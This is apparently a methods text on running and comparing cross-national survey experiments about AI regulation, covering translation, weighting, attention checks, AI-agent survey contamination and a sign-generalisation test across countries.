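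Lundgren and Tallberg chose countries that differed in region, regime type, income and standing in AI. Their set includes four liberal democracies (Germany, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States), an electoral democracy (Brazil), an electoral autocracy (India) and a closed autocracy (China). These labels come from V-Dem, a research project that classifies political systems.

This set of countries is less suitable for studying rules on frontier AI. Lundgren and Tallberg measured a country's standing in AI by whether it was in the top ten of an index, which puts Germany and India in the same category as the United States. Because China is the only closed autocracy in the set, an effect of that regime type can't be distinguished from an effect of anything else particular to China.

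Splitting each of the four main moderators for the testing rule into high and low gives 16 combinations, too many for seven countries to cover. A more modest aim is at least two countries near each end of every moderator. The table shows one set that nearly meets this aim, using Pew's figures for trust and concern. Dashes mark figures that researchers would need to find or collect in a pilot survey.

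| Country | Leading frontier developers | Regime | Trust own country to regulate AI | More concerned than excited about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Democracy | 44% | 50% |
| China | Yes | One-party state | – | – |
| Vietnam | No | One-party state | – | – |
| India | No | Electoral autocracy | 89% | 19% |
| Israel | No | Democracy | 72% | 21% |
| Greece | No | Democracy | 22% | 47% |
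| South Korea | No | Democracy | – | 16% |

China and Vietnam are both one-party states, but only China has leading frontier AI developers. The United States and China both have such developers but have different political systems. Comparing these pairs helps separate the effect of the political system from that of having frontier developers, though each comparison has only one country on each side.

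The weakness of this set is that, among the four countries with figures for both trust and concern, higher trust goes with lower concern. If the effect were larger in India than in Greece, either trait could be the reason. Individuals show the same pattern in Lundgren and Tallberg's data, where the correlation between perceived AI risk and trust in government was −0.26. South Korea is in the table because it might break this pattern. Concern there is low, and a pilot could show whether trust in the government to regulate AI is also low. If it isn't, researchers should look for a replacement.

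The pilot should also ask about trust in companies. Most Indians trust their country to regulate AI, yet Lundgren and Tallberg found that people generally had more confidence in technology companies than in their government, especially in India and South Africa. The gap between trust in companies and trust in government probably matters more than either one alone for a rule about who runs the tests.

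### Two reasons why a replication can fail

Suppose the experiment finds an effect in the United States but none in Greece. If chance is not the cause, the mechanism may work differently in Greece, which Slough and Tyson call a target discrepancy, or the two designs may differ, which they call an artifactual discrepancy. Researchers observe only the total gap. They need matching designs to detect a difference between the countries, but they can test whether the designs match only by assuming that the mechanism works identically in both.

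Mismatched designs can also create false agreement. Suppose a text about government testing raises support in the United States but would lower it in Greece. If the Greek version adds that university scientists run the testing agency, support might rise in both countries. The researchers would then report a successful replication, even though the same text would have had opposite effects.

Harmonising the experiments removes the part of the gap between countries that comes from differences in design. Everyone reads the same two texts and answers the same question on the same scale, at the same point in the questionnaire. The surveys also run in the same weeks. Lundgren and Tallberg used one English master questionnaire and one survey company for all seven countries.

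The designs can differ between countries, but they have to serve the same purpose in each. Lundgren and Tallberg listed each country's own qualifications in their education question, then sorted them into three common levels. Their income question had ten brackets in local currency, adapted to each country's income distribution. A single list in dollars would have put most Indians in the lowest bracket.

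### Words that call up different institutions

Professional translators turned Lundgren and Tallberg's questionnaire into each country's official languages. AI rules are hard to translate because some of the main terms have no exact equivalents. German uses *Sicherheit* for both "safety" and "security", and Chinese uses *anquan* for both. A "safety test" could therefore suggest protection from accidents to an American and protection of the state to a Chinese respondent. Lundgren and Tallberg's phrase "people's safety against AI harms" is more specific than "safety" alone.

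The meaning of "government" also varies. British people often use the word for the prime minister and cabinet, while Americans also use it for Congress, the courts and federal agencies. "Regulation" can suggest either consumer protection or paperwork, depending on the person. Lundgren and Tallberg explained to respondents that some proposals involved public regulation by government authorities and others self-regulation by technology firms. A short explanation like this is safer than relying on one word.

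A common check is back-translation, in which a second translator puts the text back into English without seeing the original. This catches plain errors but can miss differences in meaning. For example, *Sicherheit* can mean "safety" or "security", but in a sentence about AI harms it would come back correctly as "safety". A better test is to interview a few dozen people in each country before the survey and ask them to explain in their own words what the rule would do, who would enforce it and what would happen to a company that broke it.

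The definition of AI needs the same care. Lundgren and Tallberg's introduction gave self-driving cars, medical data analysis and automated manufacturing as examples. These examples suit a study of AI in general, but a respondent thinking of a factory robot would misunderstand a rule about testing the most powerful models.

### What respondents infer from a label

Even with a perfect translation, respondents assume things that the text leaves out. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) give the example of experiments on war that describe a foreign country as either "a democracy" or "not a democracy". Respondents who read "a democracy" are also more likely to picture a country in Europe. If they then oppose attacking it, the reason could be that it is a democracy or that they assume it is in Europe.

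Two versions of a text are information equivalent if they lead people to the same beliefs about everything except the feature under study:

background beliefs after version 1 = background beliefs after version 2

If this condition doesn't hold, the measured effect may differ from the effect of the feature itself, even in direction. Dafoe and his co-authors reviewed scenario-based survey experiments and found that only 14% showed any awareness of the problem.

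They also propose a way to predict what respondents will infer. Respondents know roughly which things tend to occur together in the real world, and they update their beliefs accordingly. This matters for replication because different things occur together in different countries.

In the testing experiment, respondents may infer from the tester whether companies that break the rule will pay fines. Suppose nobody cares who runs the tests, but everyone likes fines, and certainty that there will be fines adds 0.5 points to a person's rating. The experiment would then measure:

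effect = 0.5 × [chance of fines with government tests − chance of fines with company tests]

In country A, people think fines are 80% likely under government tests and 20% likely under company tests, so the effect is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3 points. In country B, where the state rarely enforces its rules, people put the chances at 10% and 30%, so the effect is 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.3) = −0.1 points. The effects have opposite signs even though the texts were identical and nobody cared who ran the tests.

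Lundgren and Tallberg used balanced introductions, neutral and parallel options of similar length, and balanced scales in the opening questions to guard against this problem. Respondents can still draw their own conclusions from the wording. "Technological innovation" may suggest new jobs, looser rules or profits for American companies, and a Brazilian is more likely than an American to think that the profits will go abroad.

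Dafoe and colleagues tested three remedies in four survey experiments:

- Asking people to think about the scenario in the abstract did not work.
- Specifying background details helped with those details and closely related ones, but not with others. The testing vignette could state that companies pay the same fine in both versions.
- Describing a situation in which something close to chance decided the feature tended to balance all background beliefs, though it raised other issues. In the testing vignette, a committee could split evenly over who should run the tests and settle the matter by drawing lots.

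Researchers can use a placebo test to check whether a remedy worked, by asking about a background belief that should not differ between the groups. In the testing experiment, they could ask how likely fines are, or whether the rule covers foreign companies. If assignment to the government group raises these answers more in some countries than in others, the experiment is varying more than the tester, and by different amounts across countries.

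Information equivalence matters less when researchers want to know the effect of the words themselves. A campaigner choosing between the slogans "safety rules" and "rules for innovation" wants to know the whole effect of each slogan, including what people infer from it.

### Respondents who picture a particular country

Vignettes about international competition often mention an unnamed "foreign country". *Thinking Generically and Specifically in International Relations Survey Experiments* (2023) reports experiments in Brazil, China, Japan, Sweden and Ukraine on support for war. The researchers encouraged respondents to think in the abstract, but around 20% thought of a specific country. This did not detectably change the average effects, but the effects could change when people pictured a country that contradicted the text, such as a dictatorship when the text described a democracy.

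Respondents are probably especially likely to picture a specific country when a vignette describes an unnamed rival building powerful AI, because there are so few candidates. Many Americans would picture China, and many Chinese respondents would picture the United States. An American who reads that the rival is a democracy but still pictures China has received a contradictory treatment. Researchers can add one question afterwards about which country people had in mind, to see how often it contradicted the vignette in each sample.

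### Adapting an American vignette

The original American vignette might say that Congress is considering a law requiring a federal safety test for the most powerful AI systems, and that critics warn the delay could let China win the AI race. Almost all of this wording would have to change for use in other countries.

| American wording | Possible change abroad | What the change costs |
|---|---|---|
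| Congress is considering a law | The national parliament in Greece, or "the authorities" in China | Chinese respondents may assume that leaders have already decided |
| A federal safety test | A test by a national agency | EU law already sets duties for the most powerful models, so the rule adds less in Greece |
| China could win the AI race | "The United States" in China, or "other countries" in Greece | Greece has no lead to lose, so a warning about national power becomes one about business |

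The researchers could use the American text in every country, but Greeks would then be judging a foreign country's law. They could write a local version for each country, which keeps the role of each phrase but makes it hard to prove that the versions match. Or they could use one neutral version everywhere, including the United States, that refers to "the national legislature" and "other countries". The surveys would then be comparable with one another but not with the original American study.

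Slough and Tyson recommend changing one thing at a time, and their sequence can be used to measure the cost of the neutral version. Researchers first run the same design in several settings, then vary the design within a single setting, and only then vary both. In this case, some Americans would read the original vignette and others the neutral one. Suppose government testing raises support by 0.6 points with the original text and 0.4 with the neutral text, and by 0.1 in Greece with the neutral text:

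0.6 − 0.1 = (0.6 − 0.4) + (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.2 + 0.3

Ignoring chance, the rewording accounts for 0.2 points of the gap and the move to Greece for 0.3. Without the extra American group, researchers would have attributed the whole 0.5-point gap to the move to Greece. Slough and Tyson point out a limit to this calculation, which is that the effect of rewording may differ between countries. Adding the extra group also means researchers must either pay to recruit more Americans or split the existing sample into smaller groups.

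### Different habits in using a scale

People also differ in how they use rating scales. Besides the tendency to agree with any statement, some people avoid the ends of a scale and others choose them often. When these habits are more common in one country than another, average ratings differ even if opinions don't.

Chinese respondents rated all the proposals higher than people in the other six countries did. Lundgren and Tallberg think this probably reflects a response style rather than greater enthusiasm. Answers to their opening question, on whether AI requires regulation, also suggest that people in different countries use the scale differently. The answers varied less in China (standard deviation 1.0) than in India (almost 2.0). After adjusting for traits such as age and education, Chinese respondents gave a lower average answer than Britons but were, if anything, more likely to choose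 5 or above. Which of these two countries looks more supportive therefore depends on whether researchers compare average answers or the share of answers at 5 or above.

Comparing two ratings by the same people solves part of the problem. Suppose someone's real support is 5 for a safety rule and 4 for an innovation rule. If everyone in a country rates everything one point too high, the ratings become 6 and 5, and the gap is still 1. If people instead stay close to the middle of the scale and halve their distance from 4, the ratings become 4.5 and 4, and the gap shrinks to 0.5.

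A forced choice gives the same result in all three cases because the respondent only has to pick the preferred rule, which is why Lundgren and Tallberg treated choices as their main measure. In their data, ranking countries by the gap between safety and innovation ratings gave much the same order as the choices did. The high Chinese ratings therefore seem to have affected the overall level of the ratings far more than the gap between safety and innovation.

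In forced choices, respondents picked the first proposal 55.8% of the time, whatever its content. This did not favor any feature, because each appeared equally often in both positions. But choosing by position or clicking carelessly makes real preferences look weaker. If 20% of respondents choose at random, a true 60% preference for safety appears as 58%. Effects will therefore look smaller in a country whose panel contains more careless respondents.

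### Asking about government where criticism is risky

Researchers can ask many questions about AI policy in an authoritarian country. Lundgren and Tallberg's Chinese respondents read an introduction that mentioned facial recognition, over-policing and violations of privacy, then compared rules for AI in policing. They also rated their confidence in the government. Questions about named leaders or alternatives to the ruling party are much harder to ask, and Chinese rules require foreign researchers to work through licensed local survey firms.

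Respondents may not answer candidly even where researchers are allowed to ask a question. How far caution distorts an experiment depends on what the experiment varies. If cautious respondents add a point to their rating of every rule, the difference between a strict test and a lenient one is unaffected. But the testing experiment compares a government agency with companies, and caution could raise only the government version's rating. Lundgren and Tallberg found a stronger preference for government rules in China than in any other country they studied, and caution may explain part of that preference.

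A conjoint experiment gives cautious respondents some deniability, because someone who picks an industry rule could have picked it for its other features. They lose that deniability when the two proposals differ only in who writes the rule. In Lundgren and Tallberg's design, each of the eight proposals could appear with any of the other seven, and only one of those seven differed in this way, so about one pair in seven offered no deniability.

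A list experiment gives respondents more protection. Half of them see three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half also see a sensitive one, such as "companies would test AI more honestly than the government". If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement, although nobody has revealed their own answer to it. If only 15% agree when asked directly, the 15-point difference estimates how many people hide their opinion. List experiments need large samples because the answers to the harmless statements add a lot of random variation.

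If many people in China and Vietnam hide their views, researchers can replace the government and company versions there with a less sensitive contrast, such as a short test against a long one. Respondents there would then answer a different question from those in the other five countries. The claim about who should run the tests would no longer cover any one-party state, and it would leave out China, one of the two countries where the leading frontier developers are based.

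## Online panels, weights and statistical power

Careful translation and matched designs ensure that people in each country answer the same question. How researchers recruit those people determines whether their answers represent the country, and how precisely. The main multi-country experiments on AI rules have recruited respondents through online panels, pools of people who sign up to take surveys for small rewards.

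### Who joins a panel

Anyone can join an opt-in panel, usually through an online advertisement or an email list. In a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from the population and invite only them. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) explains that people who rush through surveys to collect rewards are mainly a problem for opt-in panels, because nobody can volunteer for a random draw. Recruitment may also affect the traits that matter most for AI governance. Jost (2026) argues that political knowledge and trust in political institutions can differ systematically with how researchers recruited their respondents.

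Survey companies try to make an opt-in sample resemble a country by setting quotas, which are target numbers for each group. Once enough men have answered, for example, the company admits only women. But quotas on age, gender and education control only those three traits. A graduate in Mumbai and a graduate in a village count toward the same education quota, and people without internet access cannot take part.

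A sample from an online panel can be far from a cross-section of the country. *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) reports a 2019 experiment on which algorithms people would prohibit. The 932 respondents came from opt-in panels in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China. Ehret describes the Indian respondents as biased towards urban, educated men. Of the Indian respondents, 30% were women, the average age was about 28, and the most common qualification was a bachelor's degree.

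Lundgren and Tallberg used much larger samples, with quotas on age, gender and education, but still reached few people with little schooling. In the table of their figures, "low" education means lower secondary school or less, and "high" means a bachelor's degree or more. The effective sample sizes are calculated from the published weights, as explained below.

| Country | Respondents | Low education | High education | Spread of weights (standard deviation) | Effective sample size | Passed attention check |
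|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2,066 | 9.7% | 32.5% | 0.87 | 1,176 | 58.5% |
| China | 2,036 | 14.6% | 46.0% | 0.24 | 1,925 | 69.0% |
| Germany | 2,010 | 11.9% | 24.9% | 0.16 | 1,960 | 59.9% |
| India | 2,060 | 5.2% | 58.4% | 2.39 | 307 | 47.4% |
| South Africa | 2,026 | 3.8% | 21.7% | 2.37 | 306 | 71.5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,029 | 3.0% | 42.9% | 1.89 | 444 | 61.7% |
| United States | 2,012 | 7.3% | 40.7% | 0.23 | 1,911 | 56.5% |

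More than half of the Indian sample had a degree or expected to get one; people still in education were asked to give the level they expected to reach. Nearly half were under 35.

### What weighting costs

Dynata, the company that ran the seven-country survey, used rim weighting to correct such imbalances. This method adjusts the sample to match the population on one trait at a time, repeating the cycle until age, gender and education all match.

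Suppose that 10% of a sample of 1,000 have little schooling, compared with 40% of the population. Each of those 100 people gets a weight of 4, and each of the other 900 gets a weight of about 0.67. The weighted sample now has the right mix, but its average depends heavily on 100 people, and a few unusual answers among them can move it a long way. Statisticians summarise the loss of precision as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted respondents who would give about the same precision:

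effective sample size = n / (1 + v²)

Here n is the number of respondents and v is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In the example v is 1, so 1,000 respondents are worth about 500. The weights in the seven-country study average 1, so v is simply the standard deviation in the table. For India:

2,060 / (1 + 2.39²) = 2,060 / 6.71 ≈ 307

The formula is an approximation, because it assumes that people's weights are unrelated to their answers, but it fits the published results fairly well. It implies that the standard error of an Indian estimate, which measures how much it would vary by chance, should be about 2.5 times the German one. For the effect of a safety purpose, Lundgren and Tallberg report standard errors of 1.63 percentage points in India and 0.71 in Germany, a ratio of 2.3.

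In the Indian sample, the highest weight was 17.36 and the lowest was 0.28, so the most heavily weighted respondent counted 62 times as much as the least heavily weighted. About 107 respondents (5.2%) had low education. Given the spread of the weights, they could carry up to 58% of the total weight, more than the other 1,950 respondents combined.

### Weighted and unweighted results

Some of the seven-country results depend on whether researchers use the weights. With weights, Indian respondents were 3.0 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it had a safety purpose, an effect just short of statistical significance. Without weights, that effect was significant, and so was Indians' preference for government rules over industry ones. Across the study, the unweighted effects were similar in size or slightly larger, so the main change for India was a narrower margin of error.

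The Chinese preference for safety also became significant without weights, but for a different reason. Weighting reduced China's effective sample size only from 2,036 to about 1,925, so it barely affected precision. The weighted effect was 1.3 points with a standard error of 0.7, close enough to the significance threshold that a small change in the estimate could make it significant.

The weighted Indian estimate uses 107 panel members with little schooling to represent all Indians with little schooling, including those who have never been online. The unweighted estimate is accurate for the whole country only if the treatment has the same effect on people with different amounts of schooling.

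Lundgren and Tallberg found evidence against the second assumption. People with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job favoured safety over innovation by 8.5 points less than people with none of these. If this pattern held in India, giving more weight to people with little schooling should have made the safety effect larger, but it did not. The few people with little schooling on the panel may differ from those outside it, or they may have answered less carefully.

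Lundgren and Tallberg describe their weighted results as the more conservative test. This is true for claims that an effect exists, because a wider margin of error makes such claims harder to support. But the weighted result is too imprecise to show that Indians are indifferent to safety. Researchers can also cap the weights, for example at 5, which makes estimates more precise but leaves some imbalance.

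### How many respondents a comparison needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a real effect. Comparing effects between countries takes more respondents than estimating an effect in one country, because the difference has a larger margin of error. Ehret's experiment, for example, had small samples in each country.

Each respondent saw five pairs of algorithms and chose which one in each pair to prohibit. That gives 932 × 5 × 2 = 9,320 profiles, or about 1,864 per country. One attribute, the risk that people like the respondent would lose their jobs, had four levels, so each level appeared in about 466 profiles per country. If people prohibit roughly half of the profiles, the standard error of the difference between two levels is:

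√(0.25/466 + 0.25/466) ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 points

With a standard error of about 3 points, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way. For the difference between two countries' effects, the margin is √2 times as large, or about 9 points.

This calculation assumes that each country supplied a fifth of the respondents. A country with only 100 respondents would have a margin of nearly 9 points for a single effect. The calculation also treats the ten profiles each person saw as independent, although one person's choices tend to resemble each other. For a two-level attribute in Lundgren and Tallberg's German sample, the same method gives a standard error of 0.53 points. The published standard error, which allows for this clustering, is 0.71.

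In Ehret's results, a high risk of job loss raised the chance of prohibition by 15 points in Germany and 7 points in China. This 8-point difference was significant only at the 10% level, which is consistent with the 9-point margin. Ehret notes that smaller differences between countries could go undetected. Reactions to job loss may therefore be less alike across the five countries than they appear.

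Researchers can reverse the calculation to find the sample size a new study needs. With ten profiles per person, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two countries on a four-level attribute requires about 1,250 respondents in each country, before any allowance for clustering. If the weights were as uneven as India's, each country would need about 8,400. An attribute with two levels needs half as many respondents, because each level appears twice as often.

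### Dropping people who fail attention checks

Researchers often add a question to test whether people are reading. In the seven-country survey, this question appeared to be about news sources, but the instructions were to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of eleven. The pass rate ranged from 47% in India to 72% in South Africa.

A failed attention check is some evidence that a respondent rushed. *Characterizing low effort responding among young African adults recruited via Facebook advertising* cites research in which people who failed such checks were more likely to speed through the survey. But an honest respondent reading a long paragraph on a phone might also miss the instruction. If everyone who failed had chosen between proposals at random, the safety effect, which was 12.5 points overall, would have been about 21 points among those who passed. Lundgren and Tallberg found that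 preferences were only slightly stronger among those who passed, so most of those who failed were probably still weighing the proposals.

Dropping everyone who failed the attention check would remove 1,083 people in India and 577 in South Africa. The remaining Indians would probably be even better educated than the full sample, if graduates find it easier to read a long paragraph to the end. Their effective sample size would be only about 146 if their weights were as uneven as before. Differences between attentive Indians and attentive South Africans could therefore reflect who passed the check as well as what people think.

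Lundgren and Tallberg placed their attention check before the experiment, so dropping people who failed it leaves the random assignment intact. If the check came after the text, people who read a frightening text about AI might pay more attention and pass more often than people who read a dull one. Dropping those who failed would then leave groups that differ in more than the text they read.

Different screening methods also remove different people. Mercer compared three of them in an opt-in survey of 11,114 American adults in November 2024:

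- Trap questions asked about things almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station, which 10% claimed. They flagged 18% of the sample, and flagged college graduates more often than people with some college education.
- An automated service screened people before the survey began and flagged nearly half of them. It flagged people with a high school education or less more often than graduates.
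- Matching names and addresses to a file of registered voters removed 64%, most of them good respondents who had declined to give their details or could not be matched.

Mercer then counted the people who answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, a sign of insincere answers. They made up 7% of the sample before screening, 1% after trap questions and 2% after the automated service, but 12% after matching. If a team used different screening services in different countries, the results could differ for reasons unrelated to opinion.

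Mercer also found that insincere respondents often appear to lie about who they are, and that some try to seem eligible for surveys aimed at particular groups. This is a particular risk when a quota is hard to fill. Someone in India who falsely claimed to have little schooling would help fill such a quota and could receive a weight of 17.

### Answers written by AI

A newer problem is that some answers may come from AI. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) separates three cases that critics of online surveys often combine. A person may use a chatbot to help write an answer, or have an AI agent complete the whole survey. In the most serious case, agents hold their own panel accounts and take many surveys with no human involved.

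Participants on some online platforms commonly use chatbots to complete studies. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a laboratory that saw clear signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions. It also cites a study in which up to 24% of participants used AI after researchers had asked them not to. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a survey in which 34% of participants on a large crowdsourcing platform admitted using AI to answer open-ended questions.

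Experiments on AI rules mostly ask people to click on answers, so agents that complete whole surveys are a bigger threat to them than chatbots that help with writing. Attention checks give little protection against these agents. DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a paper by the political scientist Sean Westwood, who built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. A high pass rate could therefore even mean that more agents are taking part.

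Estimates of how many AI agents take part in online surveys vary widely. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), researchers at the survey company Prolific and their colleagues examined about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and flagged under 1% as probably not human, compared with about 16% at a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not given outside researchers access to its detection tool.

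In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests for detecting AI agents on 211 people who took the survey in person and on several AI agents. Five tests worked well, including one that analysed typing patterns and one that hid instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific, 12% on Cint, 20% on Qualtrics and 41% on the service that recruits from Mechanical Turk.

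These estimates are rough because each platform sample had between 76 and 205 people. Some of those who failed may have been humans who pasted in text. Both studies found relatively clean data on Prolific and poor data on Mechanical Turk, but their results differ for the companies in between. Neither gives a rate for Dynata's panels in Brazil or India. Ehret's data come from 2019, before chatbots could fill in a survey convincingly.

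AI agents that take surveys can bias an experiment towards the model's own leanings because their answers can be consistent, whereas people who click at random pull an estimate towards zero. Suppose that people in country A choose a safety rule over an innovation rule 65% of the time, and people in country B 50% of the time. If a tenth of the answers in each country come from agents that choose safety 90% of the time, the measured shares become 67.5% and 54%. The preference for safety would then seem to replicate in country B, where people are evenly split.

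Zhang and colleagues saw a similar distortion on a question about whether using AI to complete surveys is ethical. Respondents who failed the detection tests rated the practice 2.47 on average, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. Removing the flagged answers brought the Mechanical Turk average close to the average for people tested in person.

The most effective test in that study analysed typing, so a survey answered only by clicking needs at least one open question to use it. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends the same kind of keystroke tracking, along with clear instructions about AI use and open-ended attention checks. Researchers also have to keep changing their tests. Zhang and colleagues had an expert who knew their tests fully build an agent, and it was never detected, but it cost $6.23 per survey, far more than the $1 that participants earned.

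### Checking an online sample against a random one

Researchers can test an opt-in result by asking the same question of a probability sample. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* describes an American opt-in poll that suggested a substantial share of young people denied the Holocaust. When the Pew Research Center asked a probability sample in 2024, very few young people denied it. *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help*, by the survey company SSRS, proposes running a random sample alongside an opt-in one to identify bad data.

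Checking the results with face-to-face interviews matters most where online panels are least representative, such as in India. An interviewer with a tablet could show the same pairs of proposals to people who never go online. An equally weighted random sample of about 307 people would give roughly the same precision as the 2,060 online respondents. The sample would have to be larger in practice, because interviewers usually visit several homes in the same village and neighbours tend to think alike. Interviewers would have to read the proposals aloud to people who cannot read, and some respondents might be less willing to criticise the government in person.

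A cheaper design would test the assumption behind the weights directly, by interviewing 500 Indians with little schooling and comparing their choices with those of the 107 such respondents on the online panel. The margin of error for the difference between the two groups' safety effects would be about 7 points. The comparison could detect a large error in the panel's results for this group, but not an error of 3 points, the size of the whole Indian safety effect.

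## Testing whether the direction of an effect holds across countries

The surveys give researchers an estimated effect and a standard error for each country. Suppose they have run the experiment on safety tests in seven countries. The effect is support for the rule when a government agency runs the tests minus support when companies do, in percentage points. All seven estimates have a standard error of 2 points.

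| Country | Effect (points) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.18 | 0.001 |
| B | 5.76 | 0.002 |
| C | 5.30 | 0.004 |
| D | 4.65 | 0.010 |
| E | 4.11 | 0.020 |
| F | 3.60 | 0.036 |
| G | 1.05 | 0.300 |

The one-sided p-value is the chance of an estimate at least as high as the one observed if the true effect in that country were zero. The more common two-sided p-value also counts equally large estimates in the other direction, so it would be twice as large for each of these countries. Six of the seven one-sided p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05.

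### Why counting significant countries misleads

The tempting summary is that the effect replicated in six countries and failed in country G. Neither claim follows from the table.

The number of countries with a significant result can easily exceed the number with a real effect. Suppose the true effect is positive in five countries and zero in the other two. Each of those two has a 5% chance of a significant result, so the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%. A researcher who claimed an effect in "at least six countries" whenever six results were significant could be wrong about 10% of the time, twice the intended error rate. If there were no effect in any of the seven countries, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 30%.

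Counting the countries where a survey detects the effect can also understate how widely it holds. If the effect is the same everywhere and each survey has an 80% chance of detecting it, all seven will do so only 0.8⁷ ≈ 21% of the time. If each has a 50% chance, three or four will typically detect it, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the effect exists in only about half the countries.

The claim about country G fails for a different reason. A significant result in A and an insignificant one in G do not show that the two countries differ. To show that, researchers have to test the difference itself:

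z = (effect in A − effect in G) / √(SE_A² + SE_G²)

For A and G, the z statistic is (6.18 − 1.05) / √(2² + 2²) = 5.13 / 2.83 ≈ 1.81, with a two-sided p-value of 0.07. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 10.7 points, so the data are compatible with no difference and with a very large one. A and G also differ the most of the 21 possible pairs, and picking them after seeing the results exaggerates the difference.

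Even p-values that look far apart may not indicate a difference between effects. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares two-sided p-values of 0.2, which most researchers would dismiss, and 0.005, which most would find convincing. The underlying estimates are 1.3 and 2.8 standard errors from zero. If they come from two identical experiments, the standard error of their difference is √2 times that of either estimate, so the difference is only about 1.1 standard errors from zero.

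Slough and Tyson call the direct test the estimate-comparison test. They warn that researchers who informally contrast a significant positive result with a "null" one will far too often conclude that the signs differ. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and treat two effects as equal because both are significant. For example, effects of 12 and 4 points, each with a standard error of 1, are both clearly positive, but they also clearly differ in size.

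### The sign-generalisation test

*Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman 2023) proposes replacing the simple count with a test that controls the error rate. It uses the partial conjunction test (Benjamini and Heller 2008), which assesses whether an effect has the predicted direction in at least r of the K countries studied.

The partial conjunction test checks whether an effect exists in at least a chosen number of cases. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) explains, for algorithms compared on several datasets, why the two alternatives are less useful. Rejecting the hypothesis of no effect anywhere shows only that there is an effect somewhere. Requiring proof of an effect in every case is so strict that one noisy result can make the test fail.

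The test has five steps:

1. State the predicted direction before seeing the data. Here the prediction is that government testing raises support.
2. Compute a one-sided p-value for each country.
3. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and label them p(1) to p(K).
4. Compute a partial conjunction p-value, written p̃(r), for each r from 1 to K:

   p̃(1) = K × p(1)

   p̃(r) = the larger of (K − r + 1) × p(r) and p̃(r−1)

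5. Count how many of the p̃ values are below 0.05. That number is the estimate of how many countries have an effect in the predicted direction.

The multiplier K − r + 1 is the smallest number of countries that can lack a positive effect if the claim is false. For example, "at least six of seven" is false if at most five countries have a positive effect, which leaves at least two without one. The sixth-smallest p-value can then be low only if at least one country without an effect has a low p-value by chance. Doubling the sixth-smallest p-value allows for two such countries. The multiplier is 7 for "at least one of seven", because all seven countries lack an effect if that claim is false, and 1 for "all seven", because a single country without an effect makes that claim false.

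This kind of adjustment is known as a Bonferroni correction, and it remains valid even if the p-values are related to one another. When they are independent, researchers can use a sharper rule based on a method by the statistician Ronald Fisher. Egami and Hartman give it in their supplement and note that experiments in different countries meet the condition, because each has its own respondents:

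p̃(r) = Pr( χ² with 2(K − r + 1) degrees of freedom ≥ −2 × [ln p(r) + ln p(r+1) + … + ln p(K)] )

Researchers discard the r − 1 smallest p-values and combine the rest into one statistic. *Admissibility in Partial Conjunction Testing* (Wang and Owen, 2015) describes this discarding as the core of Benjamini and Heller's approach. It prevents a few countries with very small p-values from making the combined result significant on their own. If one country had a p-value of one in a billion, an ordinary combined test would be significant even if the other six had no effect.

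The two rules give these results for the seven countries:

| Claim | p(r) | Multiplier | Bonferroni-type p̃ | Fisher p̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 7 | 0.001 | 7 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |
| At least 2 of 7 | 0.002 | 6 | 0.012 | below 0.001 |
| At least 3 of 7 | 0.004 | 5 | 0.020 | below 0.001 |
| At least 4 of 7 | 0.010 | 4 | 0.040 | 0.001 |
| At least 5 of 7 | 0.020 | 3 | 0.060 | 0.0097 |
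| At least 6 of 7 | 0.036 | 2 | 0.072 | 0.060 |
| All 7 | 0.300 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The effect is significant in six countries when each is tested alone, but the Bonferroni-type rule supports a positive effect in at least four and Fisher's rule in at least five. To test for at least five countries (r = 5), Fisher's rule combines the p-values 0.02, 0.036 and 0.30. Their logarithms sum to −8.44, which gives a statistic of 16.88 with 6 degrees of freedom. Five is the better answer because the national samples are separate, and Fisher's rule requires independent tests.

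Taking the larger value in step 4 makes no difference here, but it does in Egami and Hartman's own example, which has p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.06. Multiplying these by 3, 2 and 1 gives 0.03, 0.08 and 0.06. The last value rises to 0.08 because the evidence for "at least three" cannot be stronger than the evidence for "at least two".

Researchers do not have to pick a value of r in advance. Egami and Hartman recommend reporting all K results, which requires no further correction for multiple testing. Wang and Owen point out that the full set of results also gives a confidence interval for the number of real effects. In the example, researchers can be 95% confident that at least five of the seven countries have a positive effect.

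The number does not identify which countries have the effect. It is also a lower limit, so if the result is "at least five", the other two may have the effect too. Choosing the direction after seeing the results would invalidate the test, because each country would then have two chances to produce a small one-sided p-value.

Using a one-sided test can change whether a country's borderline effect is statistically significant. In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, for example, the weighted safety effect in India has a two-sided p-value of about 0.07. A one-sided test of the prediction that safety would be popular would give a p-value of about 0.03.

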